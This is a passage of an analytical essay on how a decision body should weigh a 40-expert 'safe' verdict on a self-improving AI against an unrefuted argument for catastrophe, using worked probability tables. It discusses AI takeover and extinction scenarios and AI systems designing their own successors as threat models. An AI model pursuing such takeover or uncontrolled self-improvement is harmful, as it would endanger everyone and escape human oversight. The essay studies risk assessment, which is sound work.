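Conitzer, who studies game theory and AI, illustrates the lack of clear frameworks with an event he attended in October 2026. A working group there tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to let AI systems design their own successors, and filled a spreadsheet. One condition, making sure that the resulting AI didn't take over most of the universe with space probes, fell somewhere in the middle of a range that ran from modest conditions, such as fixing weaknesses in computer security, to enormous ones, such as deeply understanding how to align more advanced systems with what is good for the world.

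He thinks the lists differed so much because people were imagining different futures. If self-improvement doesn't simply fizzle out, he distinguishes three levels:

- a much stronger version of today's AI, which hacks and proves theorems but mostly stays in the digital world;
- AI that also acts directly in the physical world, running factories and robots, but still thinks in terms people can follow;
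- AI that understands the world in ways people can't grasp at all.

At the last level, even a well-meaning system might be unable to ask people what they want. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether you should move to Japan or Turkey. He doesn't know how anyone would argue that the second level is likely but the third is not, and he isn't sure anyone has thought much about it.

This matters for the panel because 40 experts who say "safe" may each be ruling out a different future. Someone who expects only better hacking could call the system safe after checking its computer security, while a colleague who expects robot factories could mean something else by "safe". The dissenter's case is also weaker, because without a reliable framework nobody can be very confident that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Conitzer concludes only that people can't assert that self-improving AI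 is safe as long as they don't understand its risks.

### Is the argument unrefuted?

"Disputed" is a fairer word for the argument as a whole than "unrefuted". It is unrefuted in the narrow sense that no critic has shown any of the four premises to be false, but the word misleadingly suggests that critics have tried to answer the argument and failed. Thorstad's objections to premise 2 are strong, and Tarsney has answered only some of them. Critics have not ignored the argument either. Apart from the exchanges above, Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, has replied to a blogger's review of the book.

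The argument deserves more credit for surviving criticism if critics could have found a flaw in it. Barnett and colleagues call the book's stories unfalsifiable. If nothing could count against the stories, surviving criticism would not support them. This criticism seems too harsh on premise 1, since researchers can test how training carries over to new situations, but it is a reasonable worry about a claim that researchers could test only by building the first superintelligence.

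Critics have given good reasons to doubt that disaster is nearly certain, but they have done much less to show that it is unlikely. Kraus rejects the book's near-certainty but says that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill says that a 10% chance of ruin is neither what the book argues for nor what he was arguing against.

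### Combining the verdict with the argument

The body can now combine the vote with the argument, starting from even odds. If the 40 experts all rely on the company's test report, their verdict counts 9 to 1 for safety. An argument that counts 2 to 1 for danger lowers the odds of safety to 9 to 2, which leaves an 18% chance that the system is unsafe.

| How the 40 reached their verdict | Weight of the argument for danger | Chance that the system is unsafe |
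|---|---|---|
| They share one report | 2 to 1 | 18% |
| They share one report | 20 to 1 | 69% |
| Independently, each right 60% of the time | 2 to 1 | about 3 in 10 million |
| Independently, each right 60% of the time | 20 to 1 | about 3 in a million |

If the experts are independent, even the stronger argument makes no practical difference. If they share one report, it changes the answer.

The weights of 2 and 20 are assumptions, and they differ from the factors for survival, which concern only whether the argument is sound. We can relate the two by assuming that the system is unsafe if all four premises are true, and that if any premise is false, the body falls back on the 40's verdict, which leaves a 10% risk. The next table shows how confident the body would have to be in each premise, given that the earlier ones are true.

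| Chance of each premise | Chance that all four are true | Chance that the system is unsafe | Equivalent weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 9% | 18% | 2 to 1 |
| 70% | 24% | 32% | 4 to 1 |
| 90% | 66% | 69% | 20 to 1 |

A body that found each premise only slightly more likely than not would therefore arrive at the lower figure. To reach 69%, it would need to be 90% confident in each one, which is high for premises that informed people dispute.

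The first table's most serious simplification is to treat the panel's verdict and the argument's survival as separate evidence, when both come from the same 40 people. Suppose the experts have all studied the argument. If the system is safe and they say so, they publish a good reply three times out of four. If it is unsafe and they wrongly call it safe, they never do, because there is no flaw to find. Their silence is then four times as likely if the system is unsafe, which raises the risk from 10% to 31%. If none of them has read the argument, their silence isn't evidence either way. The body should ask how likely the silence is given that these people have said "safe", not how often arguments in general go unanswered.

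The same link explains an apparent contradiction. If 40 independent verdicts lower the estimated risk to 3 in a million, the body can't also believe the argument has a 66% chance of being sound, because a sound argument would mean the system is unsafe. The body would have to conclude that some premise is almost certainly false, even if nobody could say which.

The result also depends on the starting odds. If the body began with a 1% chance that the system was unsafe, the shared verdict and the stronger argument would raise that to about 2%, instead of 69%. The calculation also treats "unsafe" as one thing, although the experts may be imagining different disasters.

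Even if all these numbers are guesses, we can't avoid using rough probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the situation with the engineers' warnings before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

### Why a tiny risk estimate is fragile

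The figure of 3 in a million holds only if the 40 are independent. Suppose that, after seeing the vote, the body still thinks there is a 1% chance that they all relied on one report. If they did, the risk is 69%, so the overall risk is at least 1% of 69%, or about 0.7%. That is roughly 2,500 times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the independence assumption is wrong.

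The same thing happens with scientific risk estimates, and Ord and colleagues turn their three kinds of failure into a formula with three parts:

P(sound) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation is correct)

Even the last part is less certain than people tend to assume. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% or 2% of the time, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Ord and colleagues think it is reasonable to guess that risk analysts make a mistake in one out of every 1,000 simple calculations.

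Suppose the company's report puts the risk from its system at one in a million. The body gives the theory a 95% chance of being adequate, the model 90% and the calculation 99%, so the report has about an 85% chance of being sound. If the risk is 10% when the report is unsound, the overall risk is about 1.5%, or 15,000 times the company's figure. Even if the body confirmed that the calculation was correct, the risk would hardly change. A second argument for safety, equally reliable and with unrelated weaknesses, would reduce the risk to about 0.2%.

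In an extreme example from the collider dispute, Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No physicist can be that sure of the theory behind the estimate. The collider may well have been safe, but the number describes the risk only if the reasoning has no mistakes.

Ord and colleagues note that very high estimates have the same weakness. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. In the body's calculation, an estimate of 99.5% would require about 99.9% confidence in each of the four premises, and an estimate of 90% would require about 97%. If Conitzer is right that the field lacks a framework for predicting what would happen, neither the company's one in a million nor Yudkowsky's 99.5% can be firm.

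### One optimist against 40 pessimists

A fair method should work the same way when the sides are swapped. Suppose 40 experts say that the system is unsafe, and one gives an unanswered argument that it is safe. If the 40 all rely on a report that misleads 10% of the time, their verdict counts 9 to 1 for danger. The chance that the system is safe is then 18% if the argument counts 2 to 1 for safety, and 69% if it counts 20 to 1. If the 40 are independent, the chance is only about 3 in a million, even with the stronger argument. A member who accepts the 69% in the original case but not in this one is judging the evidence by its conclusion.

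However, the figures can differ for a good reason. If the tests give reassuring results for 95% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones, as in the earlier example, a shared verdict of "safe" is only about 3 to 1 evidence that the system is safe. Alarming results occur for 5% of safe systems and 70% of unsafe ones, so a shared verdict of "unsafe" is 14 to 1 evidence that it is unsafe. If a lone dissenter's argument is worth 2 to 1, a pessimist would leave the body with a 39% chance that the system is unsafe, while an optimist would leave it with only a 12.5% chance that the system is safe. The body would treat the two dissenters differently because of what it knew about the tests' error rates, and if those rates were reversed, the optimist would have the advantage.

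The optimist also has more to prove, because a dissenter needs to find only one way a system could cause a disaster to show that it is dangerous, while the optimist has to rule out every one to show that it is safe. If there are ten possible kinds of failure and the optimist rules out each with 95% confidence, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are ruled out is only about 60%.
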